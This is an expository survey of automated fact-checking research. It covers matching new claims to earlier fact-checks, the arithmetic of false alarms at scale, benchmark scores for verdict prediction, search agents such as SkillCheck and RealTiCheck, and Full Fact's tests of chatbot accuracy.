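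Fact-checkers can often use an earlier fact-check even if its claim and the new one don't have identical truth conditions, so Full Fact also allowed matches that work in one direction. For example, if inflation is exactly 2.9%, then "inflation is about 3%" is also true. If a fact-check finds "exactly 2.9%" false, "about 3%" could still be true, but a fact-check that refutes "about 3%" also refutes "exactly 2.9%".

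The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which two claims match if one fact-check can deal with both. This definition comes from *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021), by Ashkan Kazemi and three co-authors. A claim and its denial can match under this definition but not the stricter one, because they have opposite truth conditions. For example, an article on whether a vaccine causes infertility deals equally well with the claim that it does and the claim that it doesn't.

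The better definition depends on how the match will be used. A journalist who will read the old article can use a match to any claim the article helps to check. A program that copies the old verdict onto the new sentence needs the strict definition, or it will label a correct denial of a false claim "False".

Most research has used the looser standard for a match. Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) set up claim matching as a research task of its own in *That is a Known Lie*. They asked programs to rank checked claims by whether they help to verify the new claim or a part of it. They relied on the links that fact-checkers had put in their own articles and did not define a match formally. For example, one claim from a 2016 debate was that Donald Trump had advocated the intervention in Libya after doing business with its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. It has two matches in their data, one article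 about the intervention and another about a tent that Trump let Gaddafi put up on his estate.

### From a sentence to a shortlist

ClaimBuster's matcher compared a claim with the fact-checks in its repository by similarity of wording and of meaning. Hassan and colleagues described it in only a few sentences, and Shaar and colleagues pointed out that nobody had evaluated it. But later systems use both kinds of comparison.

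BM25 is the standard formula for comparing words. It scores each fact-check by the words it shares with the new claim, giving rare words more points, so "Gaddafi" counts for much more than "wants". It is fast and works well when people repeat a phrase, but badly when they use different words, as with "amnesty" and "open borders". Shaar and colleagues looked at 100 of their PolitiFact pairs and judged that approximate text matching would miss 48 of them.

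Comparing meanings takes several steps. A program first needs the claim itself, which may be one sentence in a long post. Some systems have a language model rewrite the post as a plain statement, a step known as claim normalisation. The archive side is easier, since fact-checkers usually sum up the claim they are checking in a sentence. A model then turns the new claim and every archived claim into embeddings, and the program measures the angle between them with cosine similarity:

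cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction is the first number of a times the first number of b, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the length of a times the length of b, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the new claim is (3, 4), an archived claim at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

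With this method, the program can calculate the archive's embeddings once and store them. But the model has to summarize each sentence without using the sentence it will be compared with. Whether the speaker was Johnson or Macron is a small part of what the inflation sentences mean, so it only slightly affects their embeddings.

A second model, called a re-ranker, can correct some of the first search's errors. It reads the new claim and an archived one together, so it can detect that the names differ. This is much slower, so systems run it only on a shortlist, typically the 30 to 50 fact-checks with the highest scores. If the program sends alerts, it also needs a threshold score below which it sends no alert. Finally, a person reviews the remaining matches.

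Setting the threshold is hard because a cosine score is not a probability. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) looked at the top result for each of about 1,200 searches with a popular model, Multilingual E5. Almost all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, but only 38.8% of the top results were the right fact-check. An older model gave its top results scores from 0.6 upwards. A score of 0.85 therefore means different things for the two models, and for either one it may be only weak evidence that the fact-check is the right one.

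### What Full Fact added to embeddings

Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a matcher that began with this comparison of embeddings. The matcher often confused different people or places. Full Fact added a component that recognises the names of people and places, and a tagger that labels parts of speech. It then trained a neural network to predict how likely two sentences are to match.

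Two claims can match even if they contain different names. "The prime minister" and "Boris Johnson" were the same person in 2021, and some names don't affect the substance of a claim. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rumour that begins "According to a Harvard study" and is changed to "According to an Oxford study" for a new audience. The same fact-check is likely to cover both versions. A fixed rule that rejected any pair with different names would miss these matches, but a trained network can learn from examples when a different name changes the claim. The part-of-speech tags can help in a similar way, for instance by showing which words are verbs and whether they differ. Full Fact calls the result "far more accurate" than embeddings alone, but gives no scores.

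When the matcher finds a repeated claim, it alerts Full Fact's staff, who decide what to do. They might ask a newspaper for a correction, or contact a politician, as they did when several members of parliament repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers.

Full Fact has also found that generative models, the kind behind chatbots, are good at judging whether two claims mean essentially the same thing. It never uses them to judge whether a claim is true, because that requires knowledge of the world, whereas claims can be compared from their text alone. This is mostly right, but two identical sentences saying "inflation is 2.5%" can be different claims.

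### Ten million comparisons a day

In 2021, Full Fact was comparing 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences from the media each day, or up to 8 million pairs. By 2025 it was comparing about 10 million pairs a day, of which only dozens were genuine matches. When genuine matches are this rare, even a very accurate program can return more false matches than genuine ones.

Suppose that 50 of the 10 million pairs are true matches, and that the program finds 45 of them (90%) but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pairs. That would be an excellent result on most tests, but here the staff would get about 10,000 false alerts along with the 45 true ones, so fewer than one alert in 200 would be right. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours.

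For half the alerts to be right, the program could make only 45 false alerts a day. That is 45 in 10 million, or 4.5 in a million. The table shows how the share of correct alerts changes with the false-alarm rate if everything else stays the same.

| False alarms per million pairs | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 4% |
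| 10 | 100 | 31% |
| 4.5 | 45 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 90% |

An error rate of 4.5 in a million is easier to achieve than it looks, because most of the pairs are easy. A reasonably good program won't match a sentence about football with a fact-check about hospital waiting times. If 99.9% of the 10 million pairs are as unrelated as that, the program can get 45 of the remaining 10,000 wrong and still meet the target. That is an error rate of about 0.5% on the harder pairs, which is at least conceivable.

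But the remaining pairs are like the Johnson and Macron example. When Kazemi and colleagues built their dataset, they selected roughly 2,300 pairs with similar embeddings and labelled them by hand. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, only about 250 of these, or one in nine, were matches. This also explains why Full Fact had to go beyond embeddings, since better embeddings help to rule out the football pairs but help much less with the last 10,000.

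A newsroom can also raise the threshold and accept that it will miss some matches. Misses do less harm when matching claims to earlier fact-checks than when looking for new claims, because people who repeat a false claim tend to keep repeating it, and a program that misses it once may well catch it the next time.

### What the research scores measure

Most researchers have studied a different situation, in which someone already has a claim and searches the archive for a fact-check of it. The usual measure is the hit rate at 10. The table compares matching by word overlap with the best system on the main datasets.

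| Test | Word overlap (BM25) | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact debates, 2020 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Snopes tweets, 2020 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| MultiClaim, same language, 2023 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| MultiClaim, across languages, 2023 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| SemEval, same language, 2025 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| SemEval, across languages, 2025 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Shaar and colleagues built the first two datasets for this task. One has 768 pairs of a new claim and a matching checked claim, taken from PolitiFact's reports on debates and speeches, with 16,636 checked claims to search. The other has 1,000 tweets that appeared in articles by Snopes, a site that checks rumours, with 10,396 checked claims to search. The tweets were easier to match because they shared more words with the fact-checks.

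In 2020, embeddings alone did worse than word overlap. Re-ranking the word-overlap list with both kinds of scores worked best, but on the PolitiFact test it produced only about ten more successful searches. Part of the problem was that the team had only 614 true matches for training, among 10 million possible pairs. An attempt to fine-tune a transformer for the task did not work well.

Kazemi and colleagues also objected that this data records only the claims a fact-checker happened to link, so a program that finds a different, equally good match gets no credit. They therefore used explicitly labeled pairs. Their data also went beyond American politics, with messages in English, Bengali, Hindi, Malayalam and Tamil. Many came from tiplines, phone numbers to which people forward messages they want checked.

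MultiClaim, a dataset from Pikuliak and colleagues, ended the shortage of data. It has 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages, 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages and 31,305 links between them. The links come from fact-checkers, either directly or through the warnings that Facebook and Instagram put on posts. The researchers inspected 100 linked pairs of posts and fact-checks and could confirm 87 from the text alone. The other 13 depended on a picture or video, so a text matcher can't be expected to find them.

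In the MultiClaim rows, the best systems are models that had not been fine-tuned on the data, and both they and BM25 used English translations. BM25 relies on word overlap, and a Hindi post and an English article share almost no words, so it scored 0.06 across languages without translation.

The 2025 rows come from a competition that Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. It used MultiClaim for training and more than 4,000 newer posts for testing, and 31 teams entered the final round. TIFIN India, third in the same-language ranking, translated everything into English, used embeddings to find 50 candidates and had a large language model re-rank them. RACAI, in fourth, left the texts in their original languages, skipped the re-ranking and fine-tuned a single large embedding model. Both teams had a hit rate of 0.938. More than one approach seems to work well, though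 the organisers did not compare how much computing power each needed.

The fine-tuning that RACAI and many others used trains a model on pairs of matching claims, moving their embeddings closer together and those of non-matching claims further apart. If the non-matching examples are chosen at random, the model soon learns to separate unrelated topics, such as football and hospitals, and then stops improving. Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, therefore trained models on the most similar non-matching fact-checks they could find. In one example, they paired a post about an abortion proposal with a fact-check about abortion in another American state, so the model had to learn to distinguish California from Ohio.

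This worked, especially across languages, where it raised one model's hit rate at 10 from 0.63 to 0.71. Having a language model re-rank the original model's first 30 results worked slightly better, at 0.73, and needed no training examples. Re-ranking cost about $50 for 5,683 posts, or just under a cent each. That is negligible for a journalist looking up one claim, but re-ranking results for the third of a million sentences that Full Fact's tools process on a weekday would cost nearly $3,000 a day, so a monitoring system would have to filter the sentences first.

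Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, grouped all the claims that need the same fact-check, so that one search can serve the whole group. They started with a general embedding model, which had split the versions of one health rumour into three groups. One version had the phrase "heart attack", another had "heart poison", and a third was in Serbo-Croatian. They then fine-tuned the model on 28,000 pairs of matching claims. The average cosine similarity between similar but non-matching claims fell from 0.58 to 0.48, even though the model had not trained on such pairs, while the similarity between matching claims stayed at about 0.8.

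The looser definition of a match creates a weakness in their training data. If claim A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group. This is logically sound when matching claims have identical truth conditions. But when a match only requires that one article could cover both claims, each link can shift the meaning a little, and the first and last claims in a chain may need different fact-checks.

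A system could score 1.0 on SemEval's test and still overwhelm Full Fact's staff with false alerts, so the 0.96 should not be read as the accuracy of a newsroom alert. Every post in the test has a matching fact-check in the archive, but most sentences in a newspaper have none (a later section covers how often one exists). The program also gets ten guesses per post and loses nothing for the nine that are wrong.

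The scores show that a fact-checker who types in a claim can now nearly always find an earlier article about it, if one exists in the same language. The true success rate may be a little higher, because Peng and colleagues found that many valid links were missing from the data.

### Claims that change as they spread

People rarely repeat a rumour word for word. Magomere and colleagues tested how typical changes, such as spelling mistakes, different names or a switch to another dialect, affect matching a claim to an earlier fact-check. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to edit claims from the 2022 CheckThat! competition and then to check that the original fact-check still applied.

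The measure is an average over all searches, where a search scores 1 point if the right fact-check comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third of a point if it comes third, and so on. The table shows the results for a small, widely used embedding model (all-mpnet-base-v2) and a large one built from a language model (NV-Embed-v2). The last column shows the small model's results after GPT-4o had rewritten the edited claims in a standard form.

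| Edit | Small model, before → after | Large model, before → after | Small model, edited claims rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and slang | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Negation | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.79 |
| All names replaced | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.73 |

Putting a claim in capital letters lowered one model's score by 35 points out of 100, because the model processed "APPLE" and "apple" as different words. Ignoring capitals fixes this, and models that did so lost no points. For most edits, a good re-ranker recovered part of the loss but not all of it, because it can only reorder the fact-checks already on the shortlist.

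The result for negation is harder to interpret. The model Sentence-T5 scored 27 points lower when a claim was rewritten as its denial. Magomere and colleagues count this as a weakness and attribute it to the model's training, which pushed contradictory sentences apart. By Full Fact's definition, though, a claim and its denial don't match, so the test counted a correct result as an error. Someone choosing a model for a newsroom would have to decide whether a claim should match its denial before using this result.

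Replacing names hurt performance more in a second dataset, where the program had to match tweets with whole articles. Even the large model lost 13 points on this dataset. An article repeats the original names many times, which probably makes a claim with other names look like a different story.

The rewriting results look better than they should because the same model both made the edits and removed them. But rewriting also helped on real claims that people had sent in, which came from Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers run tiplines on WhatsApp and elsewhere. Rewriting alone raised the small model's score on these claims from 0.53 to 0.58, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 0.62.

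The large model's score fell from 0.97 or 0.98 on the competition data to 0.64 on Meedan's claims, even though it had fewer fact-checks to search (1,261 instead of 14,231). Meedan's messages were newer, covered other topics and were much longer, averaging 150 words against 42. A long forwarded message may contain several claims and a lot of chat, and the embedding has to represent all of it. A fact-checker with a tipline should expect results closer to 0.64 than to 0.97.

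### Weaker languages and favourite fact-checks

In the SemEval results, the best system scored higher in Malay (1.0) than in English (0.92), despite the usual complaint that software works best in English, because the Malay archive was much smaller. A Malay post had 686 possible fact-checks and an English one had 145,287, so the English search had over 200 times as many possible wrong matches.

Most systems did worse on Polish and Turkish, which were in the test but not in the training data. Peng and colleagues, who organised the test, took this as a sign that matching systems still perform poorly on languages they were not trained on. They may be right, but BM25, which is not trained, also did worst on Polish, so the Polish posts may simply have been difficult.

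Matching across languages is harder, as the gap between 0.96 and 0.86 shows. A matcher could also help most here, because a small newsroom can't know what fact-checkers have published in forty languages. But most of the cross-language pairs researchers have collected have English on one side. When Ramponi and colleagues removed those from their test, only 118 of 929 pairs were left. There is much less evidence on how well matching works when neither language is English, such as finding the right Polish fact-check for a Turkish post.

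Language models that judge whether a fact-check is relevant to a post also do worse when the two are in different languages. Vykopal and colleagues tested six open models on pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages. With English instructions, the average macro F1 was 0.67 for pairs in the same language and 0.61 for pairs in different languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the texts often lowered the score. The best model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.80, although one other model improved. Users of a weaker model may therefore get better results by writing instructions in English, even for a Bengali post, which is easier for developers than for Bengali fact-checkers.

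Vykopal and colleagues also noticed that some fact-checks come up far too often, a problem they call retrieval bias. The most frequent top result in their searches, ranked first for 12 posts, was a scrap of computer code that had got into the archive by accident. An article about a supposed new Australian law came first for six posts, and a bare link to a file came first for five. Fact-checks about COVID-19 and Ukraine were also common.

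The code and the link are plain errors and would be easy to remove from the archive. The popular topics are weaker evidence of bias. People posted a great deal about COVID-19, so even a perfect matcher would return many fact-checks about it, and the counts don't separate right results from wrong ones. Vaguely worded fact-checks are still a real risk, because they can be fairly close to many posts and crowd out the specific article someone needs.

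A language model can filter out some of these. Filtering the candidates with Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts with the right fact-check in first place from 38.8% to 63.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, the share was almost unchanged at 38.9%. Advice to add a language model should therefore name the model and include a test on the newsroom's own archive.

### Verdicts that have gone out of date

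A program can match a new claim to a relevant fact-check and still mislead, because the facts may have changed since the fact-check was written. The data from Shaar and colleagues include a Snopes fact-check of tweets that falsely claimed Kim Kardashian and Kanye West had announced their divorce in October 2018. Kardashian did file for divorce in February 2021. A post about the split that month would have closely resembled the 2018 tweets, and a program that ignored dates would have linked it to the old debunking.

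None of the improvements described so far would prevent this. Better embeddings would make the match stronger, since the two posts say the same thing. Training on similar wrong answers would help only if some of them were wrong because of their date. This is unlikely, because training pairs are usually collected from posts that fact-checkers linked to an article, usually around the time they wrote it.

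Full Fact limits the problem of outdated matches by comparing the day's media only with recent fact-checks. This also reduces the number of comparisons, but it misses rumours that return after years, whose fact-checks are some of the best candidates for reuse. A system that searches the whole archive could at least show the date of the fact-check next to the match and warn the user when the claim contains a figure that changes from month to month.

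Some verdicts stay correct longer than others. The verdict on another claim from the 2016 debates, that Richard Nixon released his tax returns while he was under audit, will not change. But a claim about the current rate of inflation may need a new verdict within weeks. The journalist can still use the old article to see which statistic to check and where to find it, but someone has to look up the new figure.

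## Predicting whether a claim is true

When the archive has no fact-check of a claim, or only an outdated one, someone has to reach a new verdict. Researchers have tried four main designs for a program that does this, and they differ mostly in how much information the program is given.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording classifier | The claim, sometimes with the speaker's name | A label, such as "False" |
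| Knowledge-graph look-up | The claim as a simple statement of fact, and a database of such facts | Confirmed, contradicted or missing, or a plausibility score |
| Evidence checker | The claim and a collection of documents | A label and the passages behind it |
| Search agent | The claim and a search engine | A label, an explanation and a record of the searches |

### Judging a claim by its wording

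LIAR, a dataset William Wang released in 2017, contains about 12,800 short statements that PolitiFact had checked. A classifier learns from most of them and predicts which of PolitiFact's six labels the others received. The best model in Wang's paper got about 27% right, while always choosing the most common label would have got about 21% right.

The score measures how well a program can imitate PolitiFact's verdicts without checking anything. LIAR contains no evidence, as Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, so a classifier trained on it can only learn which words, topics and speakers tend to go with which label. It has to give "inflation is 2.5%" the same verdict every month, even if the rate has changed. If it also sees the speaker's name, it will tend to give a politician with a poor record a worse rating,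 even when the claim is true.

Large language models complicate this, because a model given only the claim may still draw on facts from its training data, which may include PolitiFact's article. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 beat earlier models at sorting LIAR's statements into two classes. But built-in knowledge is of limited help with finer labels. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models without web access had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's claims.

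### Looking a claim up in a graph of facts

A knowledge graph stores each fact as two things and the link between them, such as Lesotho, "has capital", Maseru. To check a claim, a program turns it into the same form and looks for it in the graph. If the graph gives a different capital, the claim is wrong. If the graph has no entry, the program can't conclude anything, because the claim may be true but missing from the graph.

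A looser method looks for a chain of links. The graph may not record that someone was born in Lesotho, but it may record that she was born in Maseru and that Maseru is in Lesotho. The program treats a short chain through specific things as good support, but gives little weight to a chain through something very general, since almost any two people are connected by both being human.

Researchers usually test these programs by mixing true facts with invented ones, such as the wrong capital for a country, and measuring how often the true ones get the higher score. This tests whether the programs can judge plausibility, but successful rumours are usually plausible too. Most political claims also don't fit the format. To look up George Osborne's claim that household income was rising, someone would first have to define income and choose a period. ClaimBuster did similar look-ups by sending questions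 to Wolfram Alpha, with the same limits.

### Testing a claim against documents

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, uses ordinary text instead of a database. It has over 185,000 claims, which people wrote for the dataset and checked against Wikipedia. A program has to find the relevant sentences in Wikipedia and decide whether they support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information.

A high score on FEVER shows that a program can find and read a passage in an encyclopedia, but politicians rarely make claims that an encyclopedia can settle. Models could also guess some of the answers from the wording of the claims. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) note in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* that models trained on such data often react to how a claim is worded.

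AVeriTeC, which followed in 2023, uses real claims that fact-checkers had already checked. Annotators broke each fact-check down into questions and answered them using the web. One claim, made by the American congressman Morgan Griffith in 2020, was that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators asked what emissions were in 2007 (7,371 million tonnes), what they had fallen to by 2017 (about 6,472 million), and whether they rose after that (they did, by an estimated 3.4% in 2018). The verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" because, as with Osborne's claim, the answer depends on the period. The other possible labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

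AVeriTeC's scoring tries to make sure that a program didn't just guess the verdict. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many of them the program's own evidence supports:

evidence recall = reference facts that the program's evidence supports / all reference facts

The program gets a point for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence recall is above a threshold, which was 0.5 in 2025. Suppose the reference evidence for Griffith's claim consists of three facts, and the program finds the two emissions totals but misses the later rise. Its recall of 0.67 is high enough, but it would probably answer "supported" because it missed the one fact that complicates the claim, so it would get no point.

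The scoring can also be too strict, because two good ways to check a claim may turn up different facts. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim that compares South Africa's alcohol consumption with that of other countries. One checker might find the country's rank in Africa, while another might find its consumption in litres per person.

### The newest scores

The AVeriTeC contest moved on to claims with pictures in 2026. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 352 such claims. Chen, He and Li (2026) report the newest results on the original text claims in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*. They tested a search agent called SkillCheck in October.

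| Test | Best score | What earns a point | Claims labelled "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC contest, 2025 | 0.33 | Right verdict and over 50% of the reference evidence | 72% |
| AVerImaTeC contest, 2026 | 0.55 | Right verdict and over 30% of the reference evidence | 78% |
| SkillCheck on AVeriTeC's development set, October 2026 | 0.77 | Right verdict | 61% |

The three scores don't show a steady improvement. The 2025 contest only allowed open models that could run on one graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim. The 2026 contest had no such limits, and the winning team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. SkillCheck's 0.77 is for the verdict alone, and a program that called every claim "refuted" would have scored 0.61. SkillCheck's macro F1 of 0.48 is much higher than that program's score of about 0.19, but it is still low.

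Low scores on the rare labels pull down the macro F1. In 2025, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. In 2026, the winner scored zero on claims with insufficient evidence, and the organisers' baseline, which came last overall, did best on them with 0.19. There were only about 20 of these claims, so the exact figures mean little. The low scores are still a serious weakness for a newsroom, because programs do best on claims that are plainly true or false, while fact-checkers need the most help with claims like Griffith's.

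How often a "refuted" verdict is right also depends on how many of the claims being checked are false. All of these claims came from published fact-checks, and most were false. In Akhtar and colleagues' contest, people gave their own verdicts on a sample of claims after looking at the evidence the systems had found. The systems labelled as refuted 77% of the claims that people judged refuted and 12% of those that people judged supported. Suppose a newsroom monitors 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. At those rates, a system would label as refuted about 39 of the false claims and about 110 of the true ones, so only about one "refuted" verdict in four would be right. The verdict would be much more reliable for a journalist who had already picked out a suspicious claim, because the proportion of false claims among suspicious ones would be closer to that in the test.

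The test also excluded some of the hardest claims. For the 2025 set, a second annotator saw only the questions and answers and had to reach the same verdict as the first. If a second round of annotation also ended in disagreement, the claim was left out.

The 0.55 is a rough estimate because Cao and colleagues' automatic evidence scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, while people agreed with each other at about 0.5. For the winning team's evidence, the correlation was close to zero. That team had submitted only text, and people often thought the text was enough even where the reference evidence included a picture.

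A language model's training data may also have included text about the claims, and only 22 of the 352 test claims were newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data. The winner did better on those 22, at 0.73 against 0.53, and so did four of the other five teams. The sample is small, but this is some evidence that the teams' scores did not depend on memorized text.

### Searching in several steps

Older evidence checkers search once and then give a verdict. A search agent reads the claim, plans a query, looks at the results and adds what it finds to a record. It can then search again or stop and give a verdict. SkillCheck does this using guidance that Chen and colleagues derived from the published handbook of the news agency AFP, such as how to tell whether two sources are independent. At each step, the agent opens the parts of the guidance it needs.

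The guidance raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and most of the gain came from using it during the search. With the guidance, the small model GPT-4o mini reached 74.2% accuracy and cost about 61% less to run than the larger GPT-4o without it, which reached 70.8%.

These programs lose the most accuracy when they have to search for evidence. Chen and colleagues report that earlier agents were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate when they had to find their own evidence, and over 81.6% accurate when they were given the annotators' evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a wider gap on a small sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims. The same model was right on 38.1% of them after one search, 47.6% when it could request a second, and 87.3% with the annotators' evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the optional second search slightly reduced accuracy.

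The usual conclusion that programs need better search is right, but search includes deciding what to ask. The annotators had the published fact-check in front of them when they wrote their questions, so a program that receives their evidence also receives some of the fact-checker's judgement. In Griffith's case, someone had to think to ask about the years after 2017. In a small test on 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with a model's questions for 9, and searching with the annotators' questions for 16. The model's questions date from 2023, and a current model would probably write better ones.

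A larger model is not always better, even with the right evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often, and was no more accurate when it did decide. The smaller model's total rose to 196 when it was asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict was used.

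Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The models still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can reproduce facts from its training, but a journalist could not have checked them against the evidence supplied. The models were fairly small, and the sample contained extra claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, so the result doesn't show that the largest models have the same problem.

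Some of the apparent errors probably come from the data rather than the programs. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes an entry to the first contest, found that wrong predictions often coincided with errors in the data or with ambiguous fact-checks, so a score of 100% is an unrealistic target.

### Declining to answer, and other languages

Saju and colleagues tested five language models without web search on 61,514 claims from fact-checkers in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, getting 73% of the claims it classified right, but it declined to classify 43% of all claims. Of every 100 claims, it therefore got about 42 right and 15 wrong and left 43 unclassified. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got about 56 right and 33 wrong and left 10 unclassified.

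Llama gave more right answers than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is the better tool by Babakar and Moy's standard because it leaves people with fewer errors to find. GPT-4o was still wrong on more than a quarter of the claims it classified. Fact-checkers mainly check claims stated as facts, and all the models made more mistakes on these than on claims phrased as opinions.

Shcharbakova and colleagues tested models on X-Fact, a collection of 31,189 claims in 25 languages with seven labels. A small transformer they fine-tuned on the data reached a macro F1 of 57.7%, while the best of three larger language models reached 16.9%. Random guessing would score roughly 12%. Giving the best larger model the evidence as well as the claim lowered its score slightly.

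The small model may have learned the habits of particular fact-checkers as well as something about the claims. Organisations differ on where "mostly false" ends and "partly true" begins, and a model can learn each organisation's threshold if it has enough examples. The small model's score fell to 47.6% on fact-checkers it had not trained on and to 43.2% on new languages. The larger models had at most 12 billion parameters and are now old, so these results don't show how well the best current models can do in Tamil or Georgian.

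### RealTiCheck and the day's claims

Most of these tests use claims that fact-checkers settled months or years earlier. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their system, RealTiCheck, on claims less than 24 hours old. They hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 such claims over six days using the evidence available at the time.

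RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to judge what it finds. It then combines the results into one of two verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, or it does not. On existing datasets it had a macro F1 of 0.81, which is not comparable with SkillCheck's 0.48 on four labels. Using only mainstream news improved macro F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

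RealTiCheck calls a claim supported if the share of relevant articles supporting it reaches a set threshold. If four of eight articles support a claim, it counts as supported at a threshold of 25% but not at 75%. A simple majority vote often did worse than a threshold chosen for the task, probably in part because many articles mention a subject without confirming the particular claim.

For the "supported" verdict on the new claims, RealTiCheck had a precision of 0.88 at the 75% threshold and an F1 of 0.83 at the 25% threshold. The table illustrates these results with an example of 100 claims, 60 of them supported. The counts are invented but fit both published scores.

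| Threshold | Called supported | Wrongly called supported | Left to check | Supported claims among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 6 | 50 | 16 |
| 25% | 65 | 13 | 35 | 8 |

A newsroom that sets aside the supported claims and checks the rest would do 15 fewer checks with the lower threshold but miss 7 more unsupported claims. Arya and colleagues suggest keeping false positives low in routine work and recall high during high-stakes events. A newsroom looking for falsehoods during an election needs high recall of unsupported claims, so it needs the higher threshold, even though this lowers the recall of supported claims.

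An F1 of 0.83 is less impressive if most of the claims were supported. If 70% had been, labelling every claim as supported would have scored 0.82. A precision of 0.88 is also easier to reach when most claims are supported. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of their disagreement with the system was over claims on which they also disagreed with each other.

Of these tests, this one is closest to a newsroom's daily work, and its results are good enough for RealTiCheck to help decide what to check first. They are not good enough for publishing its verdicts, because about one in eight "supported" verdicts would be wrong even at the stricter setting. The test also measures agreement with fact-checkers who had the same few hours, so it counts a shared mistake as a success. If ten news sites repeat one mistaken agency report, for example, both the system and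 the fact-checkers may call the claim supported.

### Full Fact's rule

In February 2025, Full Fact said it had a rule against asking generative models whether a claim is true because no model could answer reliably. A year later, it began asking chatbots such questions in order to test them. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters now ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim, like one a reader might ask.

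In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors. Several models labelled a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok misidentified a fire near a Glasgow station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. By a count of its published list, 32 of the 39 errors concerned pictures or videos, so the trial is much weaker evidence about written claims.

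OpenAI objected that many of the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. This could explain why a model failed to recognise a fake, but a model that can't see a picture should say so instead of describing it. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But by then the fact-checks were online, and Full Fact had already seen models correct their answers by citing fact-checks. The retest therefore doesn't show how Gemini's website would have done at the time of the original test. Both companies also pointed out, fairly, that the developer channel differs from what ordinary users see.

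Full Fact is now building a permanent test, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, to give the public an independent assessment of which chatbots to trust. Staff ask the same questions every day and grade whether the answers are accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports the first results, which cover 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

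Other results from 2026 are mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in a January test with ten claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), published in August, reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard with falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so they don't prove that chatbots improved between January and August.

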